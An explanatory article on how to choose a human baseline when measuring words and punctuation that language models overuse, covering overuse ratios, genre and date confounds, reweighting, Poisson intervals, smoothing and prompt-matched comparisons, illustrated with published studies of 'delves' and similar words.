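# Choosing a human baseline for measuring words and punctuation that language models overuse

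## What a claim of overuse compares

Many readers now associate "delve" and the em dash with text written by large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Anyone who says that a model overuses either one is comparing the model's text with some body of human writing, or at least a memory of one, in which the word or punctuation mark appears less often. This is true even if they mention only the model. Comparing the same text with a different body of human writing may lead to a different conclusion.

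A tic is a word, phrase or punctuation mark that a model produces noticeably more often than it appears in the human baseline, the body of human text used for comparison. The method comes from corpus linguistics, which studies language through large collections of text called corpora. In the usual procedure, which Rayson and Potts describe in *Analysing keyword lists*, a linguist counts the words in a target corpus and a reference corpus, then sorts them by how much their frequencies differ. Researchers who study learners of English call the unusually frequent words "overused" and the unusually infrequent ones "underused". "Overused" in this sense refers only to relative frequency and is not a criticism. For a language model, the target corpus is the model's output and the reference corpus is the human baseline.

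Some writers include a lack of need in the definition. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". This excludes technical terms that a text has to repeat, but it requires someone to judge each use in context, whereas the definition by frequency requires only counting.

### Rates and ratios

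A raw count is useless for comparing two bodies of text unless they happen to be the same length. Corpus linguists therefore convert counts into rates:

occurrences per million = (count of the word ÷ number of words in the text) × 1,000,000

The University of Mainz's *Normalizing frequencies* calculates rates for the word "awesome" in a large corpus of American English. The word occurs 1,133 times in 95,565,075 words of speech and 658 times in 90,429,400 words of fiction, or 11.86 and 7.28 times per million words. For something as common as the em dash, a rate per thousand words is easier to read.

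The overuse ratio is the rate in the model's text divided by the rate in the human baseline. Kilgarriff points out in *Simple maths for keywords* that the ratio is the same whether both rates are per thousand or per million words, because the scaling factor cancels.

Suppose someone asks a model for a thousand medical abstracts, totaling 200,000 words, and finds "moreover" 20 times, or 100 times per million words. The human baseline has 9 million words and contains "moreover" 180 times, or 20 times per million. The overuse ratio is 100 ÷ 20 = 5, so the model appears to use "moreover" five times as often as people do.

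Ratios are unreliable when the word is rare. Kilgarriff notes that any two corpora will have plenty of words that occur ten times in one and once in the other. A word at 10,000 per million in one and 1,000 in the other has the same ratio, but would be astonishing. If the word is missing from the baseline, the calculation requires dividing by zero. The common fix is to add a constant to both rates, but the result depends heavily on the constant. A word at 10 per million in one corpus and zero in the other gets a ratio of 11 after adding 1, and 1.1 after adding 100.

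*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) uses a version of the ratio that counts the passages containing a word, regardless of how often each passage repeats it. For each language, it compares 100,000 twelve-token passages from the model with 100,000 from people (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds 0.5 to each count. A word found in nine model passages and no human ones therefore scores 9.5 ÷ 0.5 = 19 before the paper takes the logarithm, even though nine passages out of 100,000 are little evidence.

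The difference between the rates is worth reporting beside the ratio. If a word occurs once per million words in human text and 5 times per million in model text, the ratio is 5, and a reader of model text sees one extra occurrence every 250,000 words. A word that goes from 1,000 to 1,500 per million has a ratio of only 1.5, but the reader sees an extra occurrence every 2,000 words.

### Genre, variety of English, task and date

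The two texts should differ only in that a model wrote one and people wrote the other, but they can also differ in genre, variety of English, task and date.

A genre is a kind of writing with its own conventions, such as a medical abstract, a news report or a forum comment. People often use contractions like "don't" in speech. *Use contractions*, a page of US government advice on plain language, recommends them but acknowledges that many legal authorities want them kept out of legal writing. So a model that drafts contracts without "don't" underuses the word by the standard of conversation but is ordinary by the standard of contracts.

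Rates of use can differ greatly between genres. *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation* (Biber, 2012) gives rates for the possessive with "'s", as in "the court's ruling": about 800 per million words in conversation, 2,300 in academic writing and 9,000 in newspapers. Measured against conversation, newspaper prose would have an overuse ratio of about 11, even though people produced both. Biber (who writes "register" where others write "genre") argues that the average over a general corpus does not accurately describe any register, which is a problem for using such an average as the human norm.

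A variety of English, also called a dialect, is the English of a country or community, such as Nigerian or US English. "Whilst" is ordinary in much British prose but looks archaic to many Americans. A model that wrote like a British civil servant would overuse "whilst" compared with a US baseline, but might well underuse it compared with British ministry documents. Researchers who study learners' English must also decide whose English to measure against. Gilquin (2021), in *One norm to rule them all?*, finds a wide range of native and non-native norms available and treats the choice among them as crucial.

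The task is what the writer set out to do, including the topic, and it varies within a genre. An email declining an invitation will quite likely contain "unfortunately", while one accepting an invitation probably won't, though the same person may have written both. If somebody asks a model for emails declining invitations and compares them with a general collection of emails, the model will appear to overuse "unfortunately".

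The date of a human baseline matters because human usage changes. *Is Academic Writing Becoming More Colloquial?*, from CASS, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, gives early results for British academic writing in 1994 and 2014. Contractions, "I" and "you" all became more frequent between those years. Contractions increased more in medicine, natural science and engineering than in the humanities, because the sciences were much less colloquial in 1994. A model that accurately imitated academic writing from 2014 would therefore appear to overuse contractions when compared with academic writing from 1994, and the size of the difference would depend on the discipline.

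### Why a ratio of 5 may come from the baseline

A confound is a difference between two bodies of text, other than the one under study, that could produce the observed gap. Genre, variety, task and date can each be a confound. The invented "moreover" case has one. Suppose that, of the 9 million words of human text, 1 million come from medical abstracts and 8 million from forum comments. The model's rate is 100 per million throughout.

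| Human text | Words | "Moreover" | Per million | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole baseline | 9,000,000 | 180 | 20 | 5 |
| Medical abstracts only | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Forum comments only | 8,000,000 | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The model used "moreover" in its medical abstracts exactly as often as people did in theirs. The ratio of 5 was calculated correctly, but it came entirely from comparing the model's abstracts with forum comments.

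The same baseline can also hide overuse. If a second model writes forum comments and uses "moreover" 20 times per million words, its ratio against the whole baseline is 1, so it doesn't appear to overuse the word. But it uses "moreover" twice as often as people do in forum comments.

Collecting more text does not help. Nine billion words with the same mixture of abstracts and comments would still give a ratio of 5, only more precisely. Significance tests do not help either, since they address whether a gap could be an accident of sampling. A very high score may also simply reflect the amount of text, as Rayson and Potts illustrate. A word that occurs 100 times in one corpus of 10,000 words and 50 times in another scores 16.99 on log-likelihood, a standard test. When both the counts and the corpora are ten times larger, the score is 169.90, though the ratio is still 2. In those larger corpora,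 1,000 occurrences against 824 give a score of 17.01, though the ratio is only about 1.2.

A better choice of human text helps. Kilgarriff observes that corpora usually differ "in a multitude of ways" and that lists of distinctive words work best when the corpora match in every respect except the one of interest. That condition is hard to meet, and most published comparisons of models with people meet it only partly.

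### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training is another possible source of a tic, and it has two broad stages. The developer first trains a base model only to predict how a text continues. A base model that receives a question may reply with more questions, because the text could be a list of questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In this stage, companies pay some annotators to write answers for the model to imitate, and others to choose the better of two answers to the same request. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) describes two methods that use these choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer typically trains a separate model to predict which answer annotators will prefer, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts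 the assistant on the pairs of answers themselves, without reinforcement learning. With either method, if annotators slightly favour answers that contain a certain word, many comparisons could raise the word's rate in the finished assistant. This could happen even if annotators don't like the word itself, because it may be common in the longer or more formal answers that they prefer for other reasons.

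### Three questions that a measurement may answer

People who argue about a tic often confuse three questions. One is whether the model differs from people who do the same task. Answering it requires human text with the same purpose, genre and language variety as the model's, from a suitable date. In the invented case, that text is the medical abstracts, and the model does not differ from the people who wrote them.

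Counting a word cannot establish whether readers find it too frequent. Someone who consults one assistant every day reads the same writer on every subject, and may tire of a word that the assistant uses no more than people do. Readers may also fail to notice a rare word with a ratio of 19. Wu and colleagues propose measuring how often an expression recurs and whether it suits its context separately, since reassurance that fits a reply to bad news is tiresome in a reply about spreadsheets. Readers also differ, and Juzek and Ward argue that whether overuse counts as a failure at all depends on whose lexical preferences a model ought to reflect.

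A natural way to test whether post-training changed how often a model uses a word is to compare the base model with the assistant on the same prompts, without any human text. Juzek and Ward state explicitly that such a comparison does not necessarily identify the words that the assistant overuses relative to people. Suppose that a base model uses a word 10 times per million, and that both the assistant and people doing the same task use it 40 times. Post-training has quadrupled the rate, and the assistant now matches the human writers. Now suppose that the base model and the assistant both use the word 40 times per million and the human writers only 10. The assistant has an overuse ratio of 4, but post-training did not change the rate, so the cause must predate it, perhaps in the text from which the base model learned. Even when the base model and the assistant do differ, the difference alone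 does not show which part of post-training produced it, or whether the annotators' own English contributed.

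## How a word's score changes with the reference corpus

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, write 9,953 medical abstracts from summaries of real ones. It used "delves" 183.17 times per million words. The paper's appendix also gives the word's rate in four collections of mostly human text: arXiv abstracts (from preprints in fields such as physics and computer science), a Leipzig corpus of mostly news and transcripts, Wikipedia, and PubMed (biomedical abstracts). GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its rates are only an example of the calculation.

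| Human baseline | "Delves" per million | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 3.20 | 57 |
| News-heavy corpus | 0.79 | 232 |
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 346 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.32 | 572 |

The model's rate is the same in every row, so the tenfold spread in the ratios comes entirely from the human texts. Any other model would show the same spread. Juzek and Ward also tested GPT-4o-mini, which used "delves" 23.01 times per million, giving ratios from 7 (arXiv) to 72 (PubMed).

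Of the four baselines, PubMed is the best match and gives the largest ratio for "delves". It contains medical abstracts, the genre that the model was writing, and their authors hardly ever use the word. ArXiv authors use it ten times as often, so GPT-3.5 looks less unusual beside them. Still, the ratio is at least 57 with all four baselines, so the model overused "delves" whichever one is used.

### Verdicts that reverse

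"Delves" is one of 21 words that Juzek and Ward selected because their use in PubMed rose between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and because GPT-3.5 used them more than the original abstracts did. Some of the others count as overused against one baseline but not against another. The table gives overuse ratios for five of them, and for "patients", which Juzek and Ward included as an ordinary word for comparison.

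| Word | GPT-3.5, per million | Ratio to arXiv | Ratio to news-heavy corpus | Ratio to Wikipedia | Ratio to PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boasts | 5.37 | 12 | 0.38 | 3.6 | 34 |
| surpasses | 4.03 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.9 |
| surpassing | 5.37 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| realm | 10.74 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| aligns | 6.71 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| patients | 4,416.82 | 90 | 34 | 192 | 0.92 |

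"Boasts" occurs 0.16 times per million words in PubMed and 14.11 times in the news-heavy corpus. GPT-3.5 used it 5.37 times per million, which is 34 times as often as medical authors but less than half as often as the mostly journalistic writers. A reporter may write that a hotel boasts a rooftop pool, while medical researchers have few occasions to use the word in a clinical trial report. "Surpasses" occurs 1.04 times per million words in PubMed and 11.16 times in arXiv abstracts, perhaps because computer scientists often report that their method surpasses an earlier one. GPT-3.5 overused "surpasses" relative to PubMed and underused it relative to arXiv.

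If Wikipedia were the only baseline, "patients" would look like the most overused term in the table. Its ratio against Wikipedia is 192, compared with 57 for "delves" against arXiv. Against PubMed, the ratio for "patients" falls to 0.92, because medical abstracts are about patients whether a person or a model writes them.

Juzek and Ward write that the model's rate for their 21 words "far exceeds" the rate in all four collections. This is true of most of the 84 comparisons. The model's rate is higher in 80 of them, though only barely for "aligns" against arXiv (6.71 to 6.68). The four exceptions are "boasts" against the news-heavy corpus and "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" against arXiv. They matter somewhat for the paper's argument that GPT-3.5 probably did not get its high rates from its training text. Its rate of 4.03 for "surpasses" could easily have come from text like arXiv's.

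### Counting error in rare words

A rate of 5.37 per million may come from very few occurrences. Juzek and Ward give rates without counts, but the counts can be calculated from the rates. All the GPT-3.5 rates are close to whole multiples of 0.671 per million, so a single occurrence must add 0.671. The model's text therefore has about 1 ÷ 0.671 = 1.49 million words, or 150 per abstract. "Boasts" occurred about 8 times and "surpasses" about 6.

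If the model had written another 9,953 abstracts, it might have produced 4 or 11 instances of "boasts" by luck. The usual way to allow for this treats the count as a Poisson variable, which is suitable when a word has a small chance of occurring at each position and its occurrences are independent of each other. A 95% interval then gives the underlying averages that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* works through the case of 6 occurrences. If the true average were 2.20, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 6 or more. If it were 13.06, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 6 or fewer. The interval is therefore 2.20 to 13.06. For a count of c, the limits are:

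lower limit = ½ × (2.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2c degrees of freedom)

upper limit = ½ × (97.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2c + 2 degrees of freedom)

Dividing the limits by 1.49 converts them to rates per million words. A verdict passes this check if the human rate lies outside the interval.

| Word | Occurrences | 95% interval, per million | Human baselines inside it |
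|---|---|---|---|
| boasts | 8 | 2.3 to 10.6 | none |
| surpasses | 6 | 1.5 to 8.8 | none |
| surpassing | 8 | 2.3 to 10.6 | arXiv |
| aligns | 10 | 3.2 to 12.3 | arXiv |
| realm | 16 | 6.1 to 17.4 | arXiv, news-heavy corpus, Wikipedia |

Both verdicts on "boasts" hold, since the human rate of 0.16 is well below the interval and the human rate of 14.11 is above it. Both verdicts on "surpasses" also hold, with human rates of 1.04 below the interval and 11.16 above it. The apparent underuse of "surpassing" relative to arXiv does not hold, because the human rate of 7.61 is well inside the interval of 2.3 to 10.6. The evidence shows that "realm" is overused relative to PubMed, but it is inconclusive for the other three corpora.

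With 84 comparisons, a few will fall outside a 95% interval by chance. The stricter 99% interval for "surpasses" runs from 1.03 to 10.5 per million, which barely includes PubMed's 1.04 but still excludes arXiv's 11.16. The overuse also warrants more caution than the underuse for another reason. Juzek and Ward chose these words partly because GPT-3.5 had used them more than the original medical abstracts did, and such a selection favors words whose counts were high by chance.

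GPT-4o-mini is a more extreme case. Its rate for "boasts" is 0.61 per million words, 3.8 times PubMed's rate, but this comes from a single occurrence in about 1.65 million words. The interval runs from 0.02 to 3.4 per million, so the data are compatible with underuse, no difference, or use at 21 times PubMed's rate. Juzek and Ward sensibly stopped counting the word as overused.

"Delves" appears about 273 times in the GPT-3.5 abstracts, and the interval for its rate is roughly 162 to 206 per million. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 51 to 64 against arXiv, or from 510 to 640 against PubMed. Chance could change the ratio by about an eighth, while the choice between arXiv and PubMed changes it by a factor of ten.

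Even a word with a very large count can switch from overused to underused when the reference corpus changes. GPT-3.5 wrote "the" about 94,000 times, at a rate 21% higher than PubMed's and 12% lower than arXiv's. With a count that large, neither gap can be due to chance.

These calculations treat the human rates as exact. That is reasonable for PubMed, with more than 5.2 billion words, but not for a small human sample, where counting error matters more. Fay (2026), in *exactci*, a guide to statistical software, compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000. If those were occurrences of a word in human and model text, the overuse ratio would be 4.5. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.042, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the underlying rates were equal. That is below the customary threshold of 0.05. But the usual exact 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.95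 to 42, which includes 1. The test and the interval give different results because they divide the 5% between high and low outcomes differently, which matters when there are so few occurrences.

### How the mix of genres creates a false tic

A reference corpus often stands for "a language as a whole", as Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, puts it, but it is a mixture of genres, like the abstracts and forum comments in the "moreover" example. The rate of a word in the whole corpus is the sum, over its genres, of each genre's share times the word's rate there:

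corpus rate = (share of genre A × rate in genre A) + (share of genre B × rate in genre B) + …

Suppose people use "hence" 2 times per million words in blogs and 20 times in essays, and a reference corpus is 90% blogs and 10% essays. The rate of "hence" in the corpus is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per million. A model that writes essays and uses "hence" 20 times per million words, as often as human essayists, gets an overuse ratio of 20 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 5.3 against this corpus.

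The ratio depends on the share of essays, although neither the model nor the human writers have changed anything:

| Essays in the corpus | Corpus rate, per million | Model's overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 11 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 20 | 1 |

The shares are measured by word count. If essays make up 10% of the documents and each is three times as long as a blog post, they contribute 25% of the words, and the ratio is 3.1 instead of 5.3.

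If a corpus combined PubMed abstracts with the news-heavy collection, its rate for "boasts" would equal GPT-3.5's 5.37 when the news-heavy text made up about 37% of the words (0.63 × 0.16 + 0.37 × 14.11 ≈ 5.3, with the difference due to rounding). The model would appear to overuse the word if the corpus had less of that text, and to underuse it if the corpus had more. For "surpasses", a mixture of PubMed and arXiv reaches the same kind of crossover at about 30% arXiv.

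Reweighting removes the distortion. It keeps the human rate within each genre but weights it by the genre's share of the model's output instead of its share of the corpus. The model in the "hence" example writes only essays, so the reweighted human rate is 0 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 20 per million and the overuse ratio is 1.

The same method works when the model writes in several genres. Suppose 60% of its output is essays and 40% is blogs, and it uses the word as often as people do in each. Its overall rate is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8. Against the original corpus, it scores 12.8 ÷ 3.8, or about 3.4. Reweighting the human corpus to the same 60/40 mix gives a human rate of 12.8 too, so the ratio falls to 1.

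A reweighted average may still hide a tic in one genre. If the model used "hence" 6 times per million in its blogs, its overall rate would rise only to 14.4, for a reweighted ratio of 1.1. The ratio within blogs would be 3, and someone who reads only the model's blogs would see the full difference. It is therefore better to report the ratio for each genre as well.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the original corpus has a million words, only 100,000 come from essays, and at a rate of 20 per million we would expect only 2 occurrences of "hence" in them. The 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.22, or 2.4 to 72 per million words, so the ratio could be anything from 0.28 to 8.3. Reweighting corrects the bias but leaves the estimate nearly useless, because it puts all the weight on the smallest part of the corpus. Adding essays to the corpus would narrow the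 interval, but adding blogs would not.

Reweighting cannot supply a genre that the corpus lacks, and it corrects only for differences that the labels record. If the corpus groups student coursework and magazine essays together as "essays", and the model writes coursework, the model's text is still compared partly with magazine essays.

### Words that the baseline does not contain

In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models continue excerpts from BE21, a corpus of 500 British texts from many genres. The models wrote "a testament to the" 163 times per million words. The phrase doesn't occur in BE21, so the overuse ratio is undefined.

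The Poisson interval still gives a minimum ratio when the human count is zero. A phrase expected to occur 3.69 times in a text has a 2.5% chance of not occurring at all, so 3.69 is the upper limit for a count of zero. BE21 has about a million words, so the human rate could be as high as 3.69 per million, and the models used the phrase at least 163 ÷ 3.69 = 44 times as often. The shorter "testament to" occurs 7 times per million words in BE21 and 222 times per million in the models' text. The interval for a count of seven is 2.81 to 14.42, which puts the ratio between 15 and 79.

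Finding no "delves" in a million words is weak evidence because the word is so rare. At Wikipedia's rate of 0.53 per million, a human text of that length would have a 59% chance of containing none. The same problem affects the samples of national Englishes that Juzek and Ward checked, most of which contain about a million words.

The more common solution is to add a constant to each count, which is called smoothing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* adds 0.5. "Additionally" ranks first in its English list, with 421 occurrences in the model text and none in the human text, for a smoothed ratio of 421.5 ÷ 0.5 = 843. "Emphasize" ranks second, with 5,180 occurrences in the model text and 16 in the human text, for a ratio of 314. If "additionally" had occurred just once in the human text, its ratio would have been 281 and it would have ranked second.

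The Poisson limits reverse the order of the two words, putting "emphasize" above "additionally". The human and model texts are the same size, so their counts can be compared directly. "Additionally" occurs zero times in the human text, but its average count could still be as high as 3.69, so its ratio is at least 421 ÷ 3.69 = 114. "Emphasize" occurs 16 times, so its average could be as high as 25.98, and its ratio is at least 199. Both words are clearly overused. These minimum ratios ignore the error in the model's counts, which is proportionally much smaller.

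The size of the constant also affects the order of a list. Kilgarriff compares his rare word, at 10 per million against 0, with a middling one at 200 against 100 and a common one at 12,000 against 10,000. The rare word ranks first if he adds 1 to every rate, the middling word if he adds 100, and the common word if he adds 1,000. He treats the constant as a setting for choosing whether to focus on rarer or more common words. The score therefore doesn't directly measure how strongly a model overuses a word.

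Adding a large constant to every rate can hide differences between baselines. When 100 is added to each rate for "delves", GPT-3.5's ratio is 2.74 against arXiv and 2.82 against PubMed. The tenfold difference between the baselines almost disappears because 100 is much larger than any of the human rates.

Adding the same constant to both rates can move their ratio closer to 1 but never changes which rate is higher. Adding it to raw counts is riskier when the two texts differ in size. If a word occurs in neither a million words of model text nor 10 million words of human text, adding 0.5 to each count gives rates of 0.5 and 0.05 per million, which makes the word look ten times as common in the model text.

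### Words concentrated in a few documents

Milička and colleagues also built a Czech corpus. One of the most frequent sequences in its model-written text is "proti proti proti" ("against against against"), because Gemini 1.5 Pro got stuck while writing one text and repeated the word over and over. The models don't overuse "proti" in general. The sequence occurs 1,017 times, or 48 times per million words (95% interval 45 to 51), while the most frequent four-word sequence in the human Czech text occurs only 15 times per million.

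The narrow interval is misleading because it treats the 1,017 occurrences as independent, when a single malfunction produced them. Less extreme clustering is common. A text about bronchitis, for example, will probably use "bronchial" many times. Gries compares the academic texts in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English, with the rest of that corpus. By log-likelihood, "staining" and "bronchial" are among the 50 most distinctive words of academic writing, although each appears in only one file, 37 and 29 times respectively.

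*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example from 409 texts of British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 56.7 times per million words in texts by men and 20.2 times in texts by women. The log-likelihood and chi-square tests, which treat every word as independent, both give p-values below 0.0001 for this difference. Yet all 408 of the men's occurrences are in one text, and only five of the 409 texts contain the name.

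They recommend tests that treat each text as a single observation. The bootstrap test, for example, draws texts at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rates. Repeating this many times shows how much the rates depend on which texts are in the sample. Some draws contain the man's Matilda book twice and others omit it, so the men's rate varies enormously. The p-value is 0.78, so the test gives no evidence that men and women use the name differently.

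To find out how often the standard tests go wrong, Lijffijt and colleagues repeatedly divided fiction texts into two random groups of 200. There is no real difference between such groups, so about 5% of p-values should fall below 0.05, about 1% below 0.01, and so on. The chi-square p-values departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the 3,302 words they examined, including very common ones. The figure was 65% for log-likelihood and 3.6% for the bootstrap test.

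Dispersion, the evenness with which a word is spread over a corpus, can also be measured directly. Deviation of proportions, a measure that Gries proposed, compares each text's share of the corpus with its share of the word's occurrences:

DP = ½ × the sum, over all texts, of |share of the corpus − share of the occurrences|

In a corpus of four equally long texts, a word that occurs twice in each has a DP of 0. If all eight occurrences are in one text, that text has 25% of the corpus and 100% of the occurrences, while the other three each have 25% and 0%. DP is then ½ × (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75, the maximum for such a corpus. Lijffijt and colleagues use a version that rescales the maximum to 1. A simpler remedy, which Gries credits to Egbert and Biber, is to count the texts that contain the word. The collapsed Czech text would then add 1 to the word's count instead of 1,017.

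The overall rate in model text can also depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In the Czech corpus, "a to je to" ("and that is the") occurs 346 times per million words across all models, but about four fifths of the occurrences come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes fell into loops in Czech. The pooled rate is an average over models, weighted by how much text each contributes, so it would fall sharply if the corpus contained less text from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

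*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares model and human text on broad dimensions of style, not single words. For each dimension, it divides the average difference between model text and comparable human text by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive chunks of human writing. The same difference therefore counts for less on a dimension where human writing varies a lot from one chunk to the next.

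Juzek and Ward used chi-square tests, which treat each occurrence of a word as independent, to decide which words GPT-3.5 overused. A 150-word abstract leaves little room for repetition, but even a little can matter when counts are very small. Suppose the 6 occurrences of "surpasses" came from three abstracts that used it twice each. There would then be only three independent events, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 8.77. Doubling those limits and dividing by the sample's 1.49 million words gives 0.8 to 11.8 occurrences per million words. That interval includes both PubMed's rate of 1.04 and arXiv's rate of 11.16, so neither the overuse relative to PubMed nor the underuse relative to arXiv would be statistically significant.

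## Human text matched to the prompt

Reweighting a general corpus can correct its mix of genres, but the human texts still differ from the model's in topic and purpose. A prompt-matched baseline is text that people wrote for the same task, topic and genre as the model's output. Researchers rarely commission such text because existing writing is cheaper. Instead, they usually turn part of an existing text into a prompt and compare the model's output with what the person wrote.

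### Writing an abstract from a summary

The GPT-3.5 rates for "delves" and "boasts" came from a procedure of this kind. Juzek and Ward drew 10,000 PubMed abstracts at random from papers published in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They asked GPT-3.5 to summarize each abstract "in a couple of sentences", then gave the summary back as notes and asked for a scientific abstract of about 200 words. In 47 cases the model did not provide one, presumably because the topic was sensitive. Juzek and Ward compared the other 9,953 generated abstracts with the originals, using a chi-square test for each word.

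The summary step imitates how researchers probably used ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT could not yet accept a whole paper, so an author who wanted an abstract would have pasted in the important parts.

Each generated abstract reports the same study as a human one, so differences in topic and changes in what scientists study largely cancel out. For example, "mash" became ten times as common in PubMed between 2020 and 2024, probably because liver specialists renamed a disease MASH in 2023. The word isn't known as one that ChatGPT overuses, and it is not one of Juzek and Ward's 21 words.

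The summary may itself be a confound. GPT-3.5 wrote it, so if the summary contained "delves", the model may have copied the word from there. A short summary also leaves out most of the sample sizes, doses and results that fill a real abstract. A model with a two-sentence summary and 200 words to write may write "this study delves into" where the original author reported numbers. Part of the gap could therefore come from missing information. Repeating the procedure with longer summaries written by people would show how large that part is.

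### Continuing a human text

In their 2025 study, Juzek and Ward used the first half of each human text as the prompt. They again sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and dropped those under 40 words, which left 9,853. They gave the first halves to two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2-3B Base and its assistant version, Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, with the instruction "Continue the following academic article". They cut off continuations at twice the prompt's length and had GPT-4o remove repetitive loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is ...". This gave them 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. They counted the forms of a word together, so "delve" and "delves" are one entry.

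| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Instruct ÷ Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 18 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 17 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did. Because that comparison involves no human text, Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 813 of the 814 words significantly more often than the human authors did. For this model and genre, then, almost all the words that increased between Base and Instruct are words that Instruct overuses. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both comparisons use the same Instruct text. A word that the model repeated many times in a few continuations would have a higher count in both.

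A word can look overused because of the topic, as "radar" does. Instruct used it 16.4 times per million words, or about 30 times in a text of about two million words, compared with about once in the Base text. When Juzek and Ward read the continuations, they found that several abstracts in the sample were about radar, and that Instruct had kept discussing it while Base had not. The 27-fold difference therefore reflects how well each model kept to the subject. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, probably has a similar explanation. The human second halves are a better standard for such words than Base is, because someone who begins an abstract about radar usually keeps writing about it. Juzek and Ward also suggest a larger sample, in which any one topic would matter less.

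The human halves match the continuations less closely than they appear to. PubMed abstracts average about 195 words (5.2 billion words in 26.7 million abstracts), so half of one is about 100 words, while the continuations average more than 220. Roughly half of the model's text therefore comes after the point where the human author had finished. The prompt also called the text an article, and a model that goes on to write the body of an article is more likely to use "firstly" and "secondly" than an author finishing an abstract. Cutting each continuation to the length of the human half would remove some of this difference.

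*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* avoids the length problem by looking at only twelve tokens from each continuation. Its corpus stores news sentences in shuffled order, so the prompt is half a sentence and GPT-4.1-mini has to finish it without seeing the rest of the article. This may partly explain the very high ratio for "emphasize" in English. Perhaps "emphasizing the need for ..." is an easy way to finish a news sentence when you don't know the facts. If so, a model that had the whole article might use the word much less. The paper doesn't count punctuation, including em dashes, because a human half-sentence typically contains exactly one final mark while the model's punctuation varies more.

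### Continuing texts from several genres

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2024) applied the continuation design to six genres. They collected 12,000 human texts and split roughly the first 1,000 words of each into two chunks of about 500. They then gave the first chunk to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3 (8B and 70B, each as a base model and as an assistant). They told the assistants to write the next 500 words "in the same style, tone, and diction", but gave the base models only the text. After they removed refusals and very short answers, 8,290 texts had a usable continuation from every model.

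| Genre | Source of the human text | Share of human words | Share of GPT-4o's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Open-access Elsevier articles | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| News | US news sites | 15.8% | 15.7% |
| Fiction | Project Gutenberg (out of copyright) | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Spoken | Podcast transcripts | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| Blogs | blogger.com | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| Scripts | Television and film | 14.4% | 13.5% |

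The two genre mixes are nearly identical, so the kind of genre imbalance that distorted the results for "hence" and "moreover" has very little effect on GPT-4o's overuse ratios. The ratios for Llama 3 70B Base are slightly more susceptible because it wrote at greater length for the podcasts, which make up 27% of its words.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as the human writers. The assistants used present participial clauses (as in "leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent about half as often. The Llama base models continued the same texts as the Llama assistants but were much closer to the human rates, so Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training.

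The published rates pool all six genres, so a ratio of 100 could come from moderate overuse in fiction and enormous overuse elsewhere, or the reverse. A novelist might occasionally write "palpable", but Reinhart and colleagues observe that such words are much less expected in academic articles, news or scripts. Judging whether GPT-4o writes odd fiction requires the counts for fiction alone, which could be calculated from the released corpus.

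Reinhart and colleagues had first built a similar corpus from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which covers eight genres. That source deletes ten words in every 200 for copyright reasons, which might have affected the grammatical analysis, so they also built the six-genre corpus. A classifier trained on the six-genre corpus to separate GPT-4o from people by grammatical features was right 95.3% of the time on the eight-genre corpus. Accuracy dropped sharply on arXiv abstracts that GPT-3.5 had written from titles. Both the model and the task had changed, so it is hard to know which caused the drop, but a difference measured on one task may not carry over to another.

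Two of the overused words were accidents. The Llama assistants overused "continuation" because they sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", which no human author would write in the middle of an article. Llama 3 8B Base used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one of its texts contained the name 308 times.

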